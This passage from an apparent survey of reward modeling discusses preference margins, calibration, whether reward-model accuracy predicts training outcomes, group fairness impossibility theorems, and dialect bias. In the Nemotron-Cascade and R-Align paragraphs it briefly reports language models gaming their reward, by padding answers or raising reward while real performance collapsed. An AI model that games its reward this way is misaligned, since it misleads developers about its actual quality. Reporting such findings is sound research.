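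This doesn't work if the error differs between prompts. Suppose the true margin is 1 on both a tax question and a request for a poem, but the reward model gives 2 for the tax question and 0.5 for the poem. It still ranks both pairs correctly. With the right margins and β = 1, the trained model would write the better response 73% of the time on each prompt. With the wrong margins, it would do so at the following rates.

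| β | Tax question (stated margin 2) | Poem (stated margin 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The two prompts need different values of β to give the right answer, so no single β works for both. The error also makes training change the language model too much on one prompt and too little on the other. At β = 1, the divergence should be 0.11 on each prompt, but it is 0.33 on the tax question and 0.03 on the poem, a more than tenfold difference.

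Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, state exactly how much freedom there is. Two reward functions rank all possible language models by average reward in the same way if and only if

r₁(x, y) = a × r₂(x, y) + b(x)

where x is the prompt, a is a single positive number for all prompts, and b(x) may differ from prompt to prompt. The term b(x) is the constant that comparisons leave open anyway, and β can absorb a. Any other change to the rewards alters the ranking of some language models.

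GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, typically divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation across the sampled responses. This removes errors in the scale of the rewards for a particular prompt, but it also removes real differences in preference strength between prompts.

Scale also matters when developers average several reward models. If one model scores A 2 points above B and another scores B 1 point above A, A has the higher average score. Tripling the second model's scores reverses the result, even though neither model's ranking changes. Lee and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained image generators on several reward models with different ranges.

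| Use of the reward model | What has to be right |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n sampling | The order of responses to the same prompt |
| Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty | Margins, up to one factor shared by all prompts |
| Averaging several reward models | Margins, in the same unit for every model |
| Reporting how likely people are to prefer a response | Margins, with no free factor |

### Reading strength from disagreement

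Yes-or-no labels never mention strength, so the Bradley-Terry model infers it from how much people disagree. Solving its formula for the margin gives

margin = log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share of people who prefer the first response. A 60% majority implies a margin of 0.4, 90% implies 2.2, and 99% implies 4.6.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, state an assumption that justifies this step. Each response has a fixed true value, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the annotator picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, this gives the Bradley-Terry formula, and the margin is measured in units of the typical size of people's disagreement. If the difference follows a normal distribution, the same votes imply different strengths. For example,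 a 99% preference is 4.6 times as strong as a 73% preference under the logistic assumption, but 3.8 times as strong under the normal one.

Neither assumption helps when nearly everyone agrees. Whitfill and Slocum compare two pairs of responses. In the first pair, the responses differ only by an obvious spelling mistake. In the second, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Almost everyone picks the better response in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns both pairs the same large margin, even though the medical error matters far more.

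If one pair of responses differs by a spelling mistake and another by a medical mistake, 99% of people may prefer the better response in each. A preference probability of 0.99 is then correct for both pairs. "Preference strength" can mean the share of people who prefer a response or how much the difference matters to them, and calibration concerns only the share. Reinforcement learning, however, adds up rewards across prompts as if they measured importance, so even a perfectly calibrated reward model can lead training to treat the two mistakes as equally serious.

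No finite margin fits unanimous labels exactly, because log(p/(1 − p)) grows without limit as p approaches 1. An infinite margin would also make the drift penalty ineffective, since m/β would be infinite for every β. Sun and colleagues cite Azar and others (2023), who warned that methods that train the language model directly on comparisons can overfit in this situation. In practice, training stops while the margin is still finite, so its size depends partly on the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. Developers can keep margins finite by replacing the label 1 with a target such as 0.95, for which the ideal margin is 2.9.

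Reward models with nearly the same accuracy can have margins of different sizes, as an experiment with such softened labels shows. In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained small reward models on about 100,000 pairs, always with the same average amount of softening. They either kept each target with the pair it was made for, shuffled the targets among pairs in the same group, or gave every pair in a group the same target. Accuracy stayed within 0.1 percentage points of that of a model trained on ordinary labels, but the average size of the margins fell to about 90% of that model's with the original targets, 82% with shuffled targets and 83% with equal ones.

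### Cyclic preferences

Sometimes the votes don't fit any set of scores. Suppose a third of users rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of users then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A reward model that got all three majorities right would need

r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)

which is impossible. The margins fail as well. A two-thirds majority calls for a margin of 0.69, so the three margins around the circle should add up to 2.08, but differences between scores always add up to zero around a circle.

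The Bradley-Terry model's best fit here gives all three responses the same score and every pair a probability of 0.5. Its symmetrized ECE is then zero, as it is for any model that always predicts 0.5, even though the true share is two thirds on every pair. Neither more data nor a larger network would help. Best-of-n sampling has no correct response to select, since every response loses to another by a clear majority.

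### The case for order alone

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only "order consistency", meaning that it ranks responses in the same order as their true values. An increasing transformation of the true reward leads to the same choices, so they think developers don't need to predict calibrated probabilities, which is harder than predicting the winner. They point out that neural classifiers are often overconfident but remain useful because they are accurate.

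A reward model that doesn't have to produce probabilities can be trained with a simpler method. An ordinary classifier learns to predict whether a response won its comparison from that response alone, and its log-odds are used as the score. This method was compared with Bradley-Terry training in more than 12,000 runs, covering six base language models and a range of label error rates. Existing reward models supplied the labels in place of human annotators. The classifiers generally did better and handled noisy labels better, but Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

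However, all of these runs tested the reward models using best-of-n sampling, with n = 500. Sun and colleagues chose it partly because reinforcement learning would have taken too much computation at this scale. The experiments therefore support order consistency in the one use where correct order is already enough in theory. They can't show whether margins matter under a drift penalty, and the optimal-policy formula implies that they do.

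Their theoretical guarantee is that a model will probably agree with the true values, but only if it agrees with the annotators on more than 85% of comparisons. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers far less often than that, and the guarantee is unlikely to apply to data with that much disagreement.

The same paper contains a result that favours using margins. If people's choices do follow the Bradley-Terry model and the true reward varies smoothly with the features of the text, a neural network trained on enough comparisons recovers the true reward up to a constant. The network can then learn preference strength from yes-or-no labels.

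### The case that order is too little

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*. They show that even unlimited, error-free comparisons can lead to a poor language model.

Their argument treats training as an election in which the prompts are the voters and the strategies for answering them are the candidates. A language model has learned several strategies, such as responding directly or checking its own steps, and training determines which one it uses on which prompts. Because the model can't recognize the ideal strategy for every prompt, it has to use the same one on many of them. The numbers below follow the pattern of their example, for a model that must use one strategy on all three prompts.

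| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total value | Rivals beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 3 |
| Eccentric | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The careful strategy has the highest total value but doesn't come first on any prompt. The last column shows how many rivals each strategy beats, added up over the prompts, which voting theorists call the Borda count. Earlier work showed that standard RLHF favours the strategy with the highest Borda count, which here is the direct one.

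A cleverer algorithm wouldn't solve the problem, because two situations with opposite right answers can produce identical data. If the careful strategy were worth 0.1 on the third prompt instead of 0.8, every comparison would have the same result, but the direct strategy would be best, with a total of 2 against 1.9. Whitfill and Slocum prove a similar impossibility result for preferences that agree on every prompt but weigh the prompts differently.

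Zhao and colleagues also give a lower bound on the worst-case loss. For any pretrained model and any training algorithm, there is some set of values for which the best achievable result exceeds the actual one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This bound doesn't show how large the loss is in practice with ordinary preference data.

Disagreement among annotators can carry information about preference strength. Zhao and colleagues accept that earlier work proved this for logistic noise, but they argue that disagreement may not vary consistently with strength, that developers would need to know the exact relationship between the two, and that some plausible relationships don't help. For example, if people choose each response with a probability proportional to its value, multiplying all values on a prompt by ten changes none of the probabilities,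 so developers can't tell from the votes that one prompt matters ten times as much as another. Under this choice rule, the worst-case loss grows in proportion to the number of strategies.

Comparisons between answers could discourage a language model from backtracking, which means stopping to reconsider its own reasoning. Backtracking often wastes time on a particular question but helps over many hard ones. In one experiment, researchers selected two correct answers to each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human annotator, preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. However, the judge was an AI system, and preferring the shorter of two correct answers is reasonable if the reader sees only that question.

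Evidence from training suggests that trade-offs between prompts are common and that ignoring preference strength makes results moderately worse. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples while training a language model directly on comparisons, and 27% of them had a higher loss at the end than at the start. In another test, people compared two language models that differed on three prompts. Training on comparisons alone favoured the model that the person preferred in 83% of 401 cases, compared with 90% when people also said how much each improvement was worth to them.

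The two positions are compatible because they concern different decisions. A correct ranking is enough to choose among responses to one prompt, but deciding how much a language model should give up on one prompt to improve on another also requires preference strength. Reinforcement learning constantly involves such trade-offs. A modest amount of information about strength may help a lot, since Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that limits the loss to a constant factor, and the number of numerical ratings it needs grows only with the squared logarithm of the number of strategies.

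### Whether accuracy predicts the quality of the trained model

Razin and colleagues tested whether more accurate reward models produce better language models, as they should if order were all that mattered in reinforcement learning. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the "true" reward so that they could measure real improvement. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of responses and made a sixth by shrinking the differences between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, so the sixth was perfectly accurate. After putting all six on a common scale, they used each to train a language model with 2.8 billion parameters.

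Training with the perfectly accurate reward model increased the true reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate ones, which ranked 59% to 66% of the language model's own response pairs correctly. Across the six reward models, accuracy on these pairs had a correlation of −0.28 with the increase in true reward after one pass over the training prompts. Reward variance, which measures how widely the scores of the language model's responses to a prompt are spread, had a correlation of 0.83. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation for accuracy may not be typical, because there were only six reward models and one was built to break the link between accuracy and the increase in true reward.

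Reward variance equals half the average squared margin between two responses drawn at random from the language model. If the margins are tiny, training gets almost no signal about which responses to make more likely. Razin and colleagues prove that, however accurate the reward model is, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as one over the cube root of the variance, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum tenfold.

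These results show that margins matter, but not that calibrated margins are best. For the first couple of passes, one of the imperfect reward models worked better than ArmoRM, whose scores defined the true reward but had lower variance. With longer training, the imperfect models' gains levelled off sooner and could reverse. The more accurate models also typically reached a given true reward with less drift. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance was also inaccurate. It produced the largest increase in its own scores but not the largest increase in the true reward.

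Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) followed up with more reward models in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and repeated every run three times. The rank correlation between accuracy and the increase in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They then devised a measure that doesn't penalise a ranking error if the wrongly favoured response still scores below the language model's average, since training is unlikely to make such a response more common. This measure usually predicted the increase in true reward better than accuracy did, but its correlations also stayed below 0.4.

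Shang and colleagues also found that an error in strength can speed up training. In a simple simulation, the best response had a true reward of 1, a mediocre but more common one had 0.8, and the rest had −1. Training on these correct values first concentrated almost all probability on the mediocre response and then stalled. When they gave the mediocre response −1 instead, training moved straight to the best one. The optimal-policy formula describes the policy that training reaches if it runs to completion, but the simulation shows that with correct margins this can take very long. The effect also appeared when they trained a language model to satisfy two formatting rules. If one rule was much easier, giving half credit for satisfying a single rule could lead the model to learn only the easy one, though in some other cases half credit worked better.

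Larger systems show the same weak link between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the language model trained with it. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and used each in the same reinforcement learning recipe. The largest gave the best results on ArenaHard, a test of chat quality, but a higher RewardBench score did not always mean a better language model. With the smallest reward model, the language model tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers. *R-Align* (2026) compared two reward models that write out their judgements and have similar benchmark accuracy. Training with one steadily improved the language model, while the other made its performance collapse, even though the reward rose in both cases.

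How well accuracy predicts a reward model's usefulness may depend partly on how closely the test pairs resemble the responses it will have to judge. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on a standard dataset but low accuracy on the language model's own responses worked poorly for training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its benchmark for judging responses by individual users' preferences correlates much more strongly than other benchmarks with the results of both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning.

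Success in one use also doesn't guarantee success in another. Zhang and colleagues tested several reward models on prompts unlike their training data, using a stronger reward model to judge true quality. GRM improved the language model in reinforcement learning but chose worse responses in best-of-n sampling as n grew. ODIN did the reverse. Because best-of-n sampling ignores margins, GRM's failure must come from ranking errors among the highest-scoring responses. ODIN's failure in reinforcement learning could come from its ranking, its margins or both, and accuracy figures alone can't show which.

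## Fairness between groups and its conflict with calibration

A reward model can rank responses and estimate preference strength well on average, yet perform much worse for some people than for others. To test for this, researchers sort preference pairs into groups and compare the model's behaviour across the groups. The result depends on how they define the groups and which quantity they require to be equal across them.

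### Who belongs to a group

Every preference pair involves a user who wrote the prompt and an annotator who chose a response, and the text may be about other people. Choi and colleagues, who set out the fairness requirement, group pairs by the user or by the people in the prompt. If the prompt asks whether Alice or Bob is better at maths, the sensitive attribute is the sex of Alice and Bob. In a chatbot for students, it is the sex of the student, which a classifier may have to predict from the conversation. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) instead groups survey respondents and examines which groups' opinions a reward model's scores resemble. Studies of dialect group texts by the variety of English used.

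A model can pass a test when groups are defined by who wrote the prompt and fail it when they are defined by who labeled it. If white annotators label all the prompts that Black users write, a calibration test on those users' pairs measures only how well the model predicts the white annotators' choices. *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses "fairness" in an unrelated sense, to describe rewards that are spread evenly over types of data, such as long and short responses.

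### What the criteria require

The main fairness criteria come from research on ordinary classifiers, such as programs that estimate how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Choi and colleagues adapted three of these criteria to preference pairs.

| Criterion | Defendants | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The average probability is the same in every group | The average probability of the chosen response is the same in every group |
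| Equalized odds | The average probability is the same in every group among people who reoffend, and also among people who don't | The average probability of the chosen response is the same in every group among pairs the model ranks correctly, and also among pairs it ranks wrongly |
| Counterfactual fairness | A person would get the same prediction as a member of another group | The average probability of the chosen response is the same for groups that share an unrestricted attribute, such as age |
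| Calibration within groups | In every group, a share p of the people given probability p reoffend | In every group, people prefer the first response in a share p of the pairs given probability p |

For yes-or-no decisions, equalized odds means equal true-positive and false-positive rates across groups. The table uses a version that averages probabilities, following *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017).

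Two of the adaptations differ from the original criteria. Equalized odds usually splits cases by their actual outcome. Choi and colleagues always list the chosen response first, so every pair has the same label, and they split the pairs by whether the reward model ranks them correctly. The pairs that the test compares therefore depend on the model's own mistakes.

Counterfactual fairness originally concerned individuals. Kusner and colleagues (2017) asked whether a prediction about a person would change if that person had belonged to another group, given a causal model of how group membership affects the other variables. Choi and colleagues instead compare group averages, for example between men and women of the same age, so differences between individuals can cancel out.

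Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, stay closer to the causal idea. They write pairs of prompts, x and x′, that differ only in the words that give someone's race or gender. For a reward model, the natural requirement is that the margin between two responses stays the same:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = r(x′, y₁) − r(x′, y₂)

The scores themselves may differ, because comparisons leave a constant open for each prompt.

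### Two impossibility theorems

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants in the United States. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Defenders of COMPAS replied that its scores were calibrated because black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. Both findings were correct, and mathematicians soon explained why they occur together.

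Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a score can be calibrated within each group and also satisfy the averaged form of equalized odds only if it predicts every outcome perfectly or the groups have the same base rate. Here the base rate is the share of people who reoffend.

The proof is short. Calibration forces the average score in a group to equal the group's base rate b. If x is the average score of people who don't reoffend and y the average score of people who do, then

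(1 − b) × x + b × y = b

For a group with a base rate of 0.5, this gives y = 1 − x. For a group with a base rate of 0.25, it gives y = 1 − 3x. Equalized odds requires x and y to be the same in both groups, and both equations hold only when x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, both groups have the same equation, and many values of x and y satisfy it.

The result doesn't depend on how anyone computes the scores, so it applies to human judges too. It also extends to scores that only nearly meet all the conditions, which requires either nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. Demographic parity conflicts with calibration even more directly, because calibrated scores average to the base rate in each group, so groups with different base rates have different average scores.

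Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a companion result for yes-or-no decisions. It concerns predictive parity, which requires that people with a high-risk rating reoffend at the same rate V in every group. The rates are linked by

false-positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − V)/V × (1 − false-negative rate)

If V is the same in two groups but b differs, the groups can't have both the same false-positive rate and the same false-negative rate unless V = 1, meaning everyone rated high-risk reoffends. In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so b/(1 − b) is 1.04 for black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. With equal V and equal false-negative rates, the false-positive rate for black defendants would have to be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants.

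### Why preference pairs are different

Both theorems apply only when base rates differ between groups, which is not the case for preference pairs. A symmetrized evaluation set includes each pair in both orders, so every group's base rate is exactly one half. The fairness criteria therefore mean something different for preference pairs.

Ordinary demographic parity is trivial on a symmetrized set, because each pair contributes the probabilities p and 1 − p, so the average is 0.5 in every group whatever the model predicts. Choi and colleagues avoid this by averaging only the probability of the chosen response. The entries with the chosen response first are exactly those with label 1, so what they call demographic parity is what Kleinberg and colleagues would call balance for the positive class. The entries with label 0 mirror these and add no further condition, so on this set the criterion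 is the usual equalized odds.

Chouldechova's two criteria, predictive parity and equal error rates, are also equivalent when the model picks the first response whenever its probability of being better exceeds 0.5. V is then the model's ranking accuracy, and both error rates are one minus that accuracy, so both criteria require the model to rank equally well in every group.

The theorems thus allow a reward model to be calibrated in every group and meet equalized odds, but such a model may not be useful. For example, a model that assigns a probability of 0.5 to every pair meets both conditions but doesn't rank the responses. Kleinberg and colleagues show that even with equal base rates, the most accurate calibrated score can violate equalized odds. In that case, any calibrated score that satisfies equalized odds is less accurate.

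How far apart the groups are depends on how well the model can predict their preferences. If a model is calibrated, a pair with probability p contributes p × p + (1 − p) × (1 − p) to the average probability of the chosen response. Averaged over a group, this gives

average probability of the chosen response = 1 − 2 × Brier score

When a reward model is calibrated, the calibration term of its Brier score is zero and only the sharpness term remains. The model therefore satisfies equalized odds if and only if preferences are equally predictable in every group.

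*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) traces the impossibility results to differences between groups in base rates and in how accurate the data about their members are. The paper studies a way to equalize base rates by changing people's incentives, which requires attaching different penalties or rewards to the same decision. With preference pairs, no change in incentives is needed because listing each pair twice, once in each order, equalizes the base rates, but the difference in predictability remains.

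### A worked example

An example with two groups, derived from the definitions rather than from a published experiment, shows the conflict. On every pair in group A, 90% of annotators pick the more popular response, and on every pair in group B, 60% do. The reward model always scores the more popular response higher.

A perfectly calibrated model gives the popular response 0.9 in A and 0.6 in B. The annotator sometimes chooses the other response, so the average probability of the chosen response is lower in A and in B:

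A: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

B: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

The parity gap, meaning the difference between these averages, is 0.30. Now take a worse model that gives the popular response 0.9 in both groups. It is badly overconfident in B, where its average is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

The overconfident model has a parity gap of only 0.24, and correcting its overconfidence increases the gap to 0.30. The overconfident model does even better on the version of equalized odds in Choi and colleagues' paper. It gives the chosen response a probability of 0.9 whenever it ranks a pair correctly and 0.1 whenever it ranks a pair wrongly. This is true in both groups, so its gap is zero, compared with 0.30 for the calibrated model.

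Overstating preferences in B can't close the parity gap. Even if the model were completely certain about every pair in B, the average there would rise only to 0.60, still far below 0.82. The average in A has to come down. If B stays calibrated, the model needs a probability q in A such that

0.9 × q + 0.1 × (1 − q) = 0.52

The solution is q = 0.525. The model has to report an almost even split where nine people in ten agree.

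| Model | Probability of the popular response in A | In B | Parity gap | Calibration error in A | In B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident in B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Calibrated | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal averages | 0.525 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.375 | 0 |

The last model still ranks every pair in A as well as before, so best-of-n sampling would pick the same responses. But the margin in A shrinks from 2.2 to 0.1. Suppose developers use this model for reinforcement learning with a drift penalty of β = 1, and the language model starts out writing both responses equally often. After training, 52.5% of its responses to users in A would be the one they overwhelmingly prefer, compared with 90% under the original margin, and users in B would gain nothing.

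Pleiss and colleagues close such gaps without losing calibration by replacing the model's prediction with the base rate on randomly selected cases from the better-predicted group. For a reward model, this means giving both responses the same score. In the example, this would be necessary on about 94% of the pairs in A. Those pairs would get a correct but useless probability of 0.5, and the rest would keep their correct probability of 0.9. Pleiss and colleagues find this unsatisfactory because most practitioners would object to withholding information at random. But they prove that if the original models are the best available, no other calibrated solution has lower error rates.

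In the example, the gap must be exactly zero. Choi and colleagues allow a tolerance when they build such criteria into training, but a small tolerance has the same effect, only weaker.

### Whether the gap is unfair

The averages of 0.82 and 0.52 are also the probabilities that two random annotators from the same group agree about a pair. If people in A agree more among themselves than people in B do, a calibrated and well-informed model has to have a parity gap, and closing the gap means misreporting what one of the groups thinks.

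*Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical analysis of classifiers, argues that equal false-positive rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair procedure. This supports the view that a gap in error rates between groups is not unjust in itself. The argument also applies to equalized odds on preference pairs, where the error rates depend on how contested the pairs are. Kleinberg and colleagues give a reason to require calibration instead. If the same score means different things in different groups, anyone who uses it has an incentive to treat the groups differently.

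The same gap can also be a sign of poor service. Suppose people in B agree just as much as people in A, with 90% of them preferring the popular response, but the model has seen few comparisons from B and identifies the popular response in only 62.5% of pairs. Its favourite then wins

0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.1 = 0.60

of the time. A calibrated model would again give its favourites 0.6 in B, and the parity gap would again be 0.30. This time users in B do have a complaint, since a better model could predict their preferences as well as those of A. Lowering the probabilities in A would do nothing for them. They need a reward model that has learned more about B, probably from more of their own comparisons.

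Calibration tests and parity gaps give the same results in both situations, but an evaluator can tell them apart by having several annotators from each group judge the same pairs. If two members of B agree 82% of the time and the model's average for B is 0.52, the model is missing something. If they agree 52% of the time, the model already captures everything predictable about the group as a whole. Even then, B may combine several communities with opposite tastes, each of which would be easy to predict on its own.

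Counterfactual fairness can also conflict with calibration when both groups judge the same pairs. If 90% of group A and 60% of group B prefer the same response, calibration within groups requires the model to give 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B. The margin must then depend on the user's group, which counterfactual fairness forbids. A model that doesn't use group membership can be calibrated overall but not for both groups. Whether group membership should count depends on the question. Choi and colleagues give the example of a teaching chatbot, which may reasonably adapt its advice to a student's age but not to the student's gender.

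### Measured differences in scores

Published measurements are mostly of raw scores and ranking accuracy, not calibration error within each group. Raw scores from different prompts have no common zero, so comparing them across prompts can be misleading.

In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of group fairness for reward models. Its groups are eight academic disciplines, including physics, economics and computer science, which stand for occupations. The researchers collected 2,000 papers per discipline from an online archive. They had eight reward models score each paper's real abstract as a response to a prompt asking for an abstract to go with the title. Since experts wrote all the abstracts, the researchers assumed that the abstracts were equally good and that a fair model would give every discipline the same average score.

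All eight models failed. An analysis of variance, which tests whether averages differ by more than chance would explain, gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Follow-up tests found significant differences in 23 to 26 of the 28 pairs of disciplines, depending on the model. With 16,000 texts, even small differences are significant, but these were not all small. Discipline accounted for about 3% of the variance in scores for the most even model and 18% for the least even.

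However, each abstract answers a different prompt, so the disciplines' average scores can differ even if no preference probability does. Users in the low-scoring disciplines may therefore be no worse off. The differences would matter if developers kept only training texts above a certain score.

Song and colleagues also conclude that the best reward models are the fairest. They base this on the largest difference in score between two disciplines, divided by the model's average score, which ranges from about 10% for ArmoRM to 263% for a Tulu model. Dividing by the average makes the result depend on where zero lies on the model's scale, and one model has a negative percentage. Nemotron-4-340B, the top model on RewardBench at the time, is second fairest on this measure, at 12%. But it has the second-largest disparity by the analysis of variance, which doesn't depend on the zero point.

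Comparisons that hold more fixed give stronger evidence. Demir and colleagues found that Skywork, a widely used type of reward model, scores the same response higher when the prompt refers to a white or male person. The shift was larger for responses that the language model had written for those prompts. The open constant can explain only a shift that is equal for all responses, so the margins must have changed as well. Demir and colleagues also found that standard reinforcement learning improved responses overall but widened the differences in quality between demographic groups.

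In image generation, *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that the race and gender of the people in an image predict its score. The study used sets of images meant to differ only in these traits, though some also differed in details such as earrings or the background.

Elle's survey-based study comes closest to testing preference strength by group. It scored the possible answers to 493 opinion-poll questions with seven reward models, turned the scores into probabilities, and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups in the United States. The closeness of the match depended mainly on the model. The ranking of the groups by closeness of match was much more stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models. The probabilities best matched the answers of people from the American South with less formal education.

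A reward model can match a group closely without favouring it. A model with small margins spreads its probabilities almost evenly over the answers, so it will resemble any group whose members disagree a lot. In the worked example, such a model would match B better than A even if it had learned nothing about B.

### Dialect

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, provide the clearest evidence of unequal ranking. They used rule-based software to rewrite the prompts and responses in 1,843 RewardBench pairs, excluding programming tasks, in African American Language, a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. All 17 reward models tested ranked fewer pairs correctly after the rewriting. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models.

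In one of the original prompts, the user asks for the PIN of a partner's phone. A reward model correctly scored a refusal above a response that supplied a PIN, but it reversed this ranking for the rewritten version. Errors like this directly affect best-of-n sampling. The undetermined constant in a prompt's rewards cannot explain them, because adding the same constant to every response's reward leaves the ranking unchanged.

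The size of the effect is less certain. The software may have introduced oddities that real speakers would avoid. African American Language speakers rated texts from one of the software's components 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural. The study also assumes that people would prefer the same response after rewriting.

Mire and colleagues then tested which dialect the models score higher in a reply. When the prompt was in African American Language, all 17 models scored mainstream English responses higher than the same responses in African American Language, by an average of 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. Results were mixed on 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, mostly tweets. Six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the African American Language version higher, and two showed no significant difference. These texts had no prompts and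 look little like chatbot responses, so they are a poor test of how a reward model behaves in normal use, but the results are evidence against the explanation that the models simply score the dialect lower wherever it appears.

Later results also vary with the task. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) tested ten newer reward models on reasoning problems written in both standard and African American English, with the same answer for both versions of a problem. Eight models gave the two versions significantly different scores. In the pooled results, the standard English version scored higher on algorithm problems and the African American English version scored higher on logic and planning, with no clear difference in mathematics. All the effects were small, at most 0.25 standard deviations.

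This comparison has the same weakness as the one between disciplines, because the two versions of a problem are different prompts. A second test avoided that weakness by having the models score single words and word fragments as answers to one fixed question. Words and fragments found only in dialect texts scored higher on average than those found only in standard English. The study didn't test whether the models rank competing responses correctly, so it neither confirms nor refutes the drop in accuracy that Mire and colleagues measured.

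The problem extends beyond one dialect. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) cites evidence that reward models perform worse in languages other than English and that training on preferences creates disparities between English dialects.

It is also unclear what a fair reward model should prefer. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used their dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. A reward model that favours standard English replies to these users might therefore predict some of their preferences correctly. Testing this would require comparisons labelled by speakers of the dialect, and the dataset Mire and colleagues used for their main tests has none.

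## What changing decision thresholds can and cannot do

When a model treats groups unequally, the easiest remedy is to change the cut-off at which its score becomes a decision. Developers can give each group its own cut-off without retraining the model. This threshold post-processing can completely remove a gap in acceptance rates or error rates, but it can't change the model's probabilities, and it has no effect on a system that never applies a cut-off.

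### A cut-off for each group

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed both equalized odds and the standard way to achieve it. The method uses the scores from a trained model, such as the probability that a borrower will repay a loan, without changing the model. Developers need a set of cases with known scores, groups and outcomes to choose the cut-offs, but only a case's score and group to apply them.

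Suppose a system shows users only the chatbot responses whose scores from a model reach a cut-off. The true-positive rate is the share of acceptable responses that are shown, and the false-positive rate is the share of unacceptable responses that are shown. Lowering the cut-off raises both rates. Plotting them against each other for every possible cut-off gives the ROC curve, and each group has its own. Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point on the plot.

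If the curves cross, the crossing point is a solution, and each group gets the cut-off that leads there. But the curves may meet only at the ends, where the system accepts everything or nothing, or they may cross at a point with too many errors. Hardt and colleagues solve this with a lottery. Suppose the best cut-off for group B lets through 85% of acceptable responses and 40% of unacceptable ones. The model is more informative about group A, where one cut-off lets through 80% and 20%. No single cut-off for A gives B's rates, but the system can use A's cut-off three quarters of the time and accept everything the rest of the time:

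true-positive rate in A = 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.85

false-positive rate in A = 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.40

A response in A always passes if it reaches the cut-off, and passes with a probability of 25% if it doesn't. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) explains that a single cut-off can reach only points on a group's own curve, while randomization can also reach points between the curve and the diagonal, which represents guessing. However, randomization means that two responses from the same group with the same score can get opposite decisions.

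In this example, users in A see twice as many of the unacceptable responses as before, and users in B gain nothing. The common point cannot lie above the lowest curve, so the group that the model predicts worst limits the result for everyone. Hardt and colleagues consider this an advantage because it gives the decision-maker a reason to collect better data about that group. They also propose a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true-positive rates. One fixed cut-off per group is then enough, so A no longer needs a lottery.

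### The most accurate fair cut-offs

Many sets of cut-offs can satisfy a fairness criterion, and some cause more errors than others. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, derived the ones with the fewest errors, assuming that the true probabilities are known. For demographic parity, which here means equal acceptance rates, the cut-offs are

group accepted more often: 1/2 + t / (2 × the group's share of all cases)

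group accepted less often: 1/2 − t / (2 × the group's share of all cases)

The number t is the same in both lines. If t is 0, both cut-offs are 0.5, which gives the fewest errors when there is no fairness requirement. Developers increase t until the gap in acceptance rates is as small as they require. Because they search over only one number, they can repeat the search for a different tolerance without changing the model.

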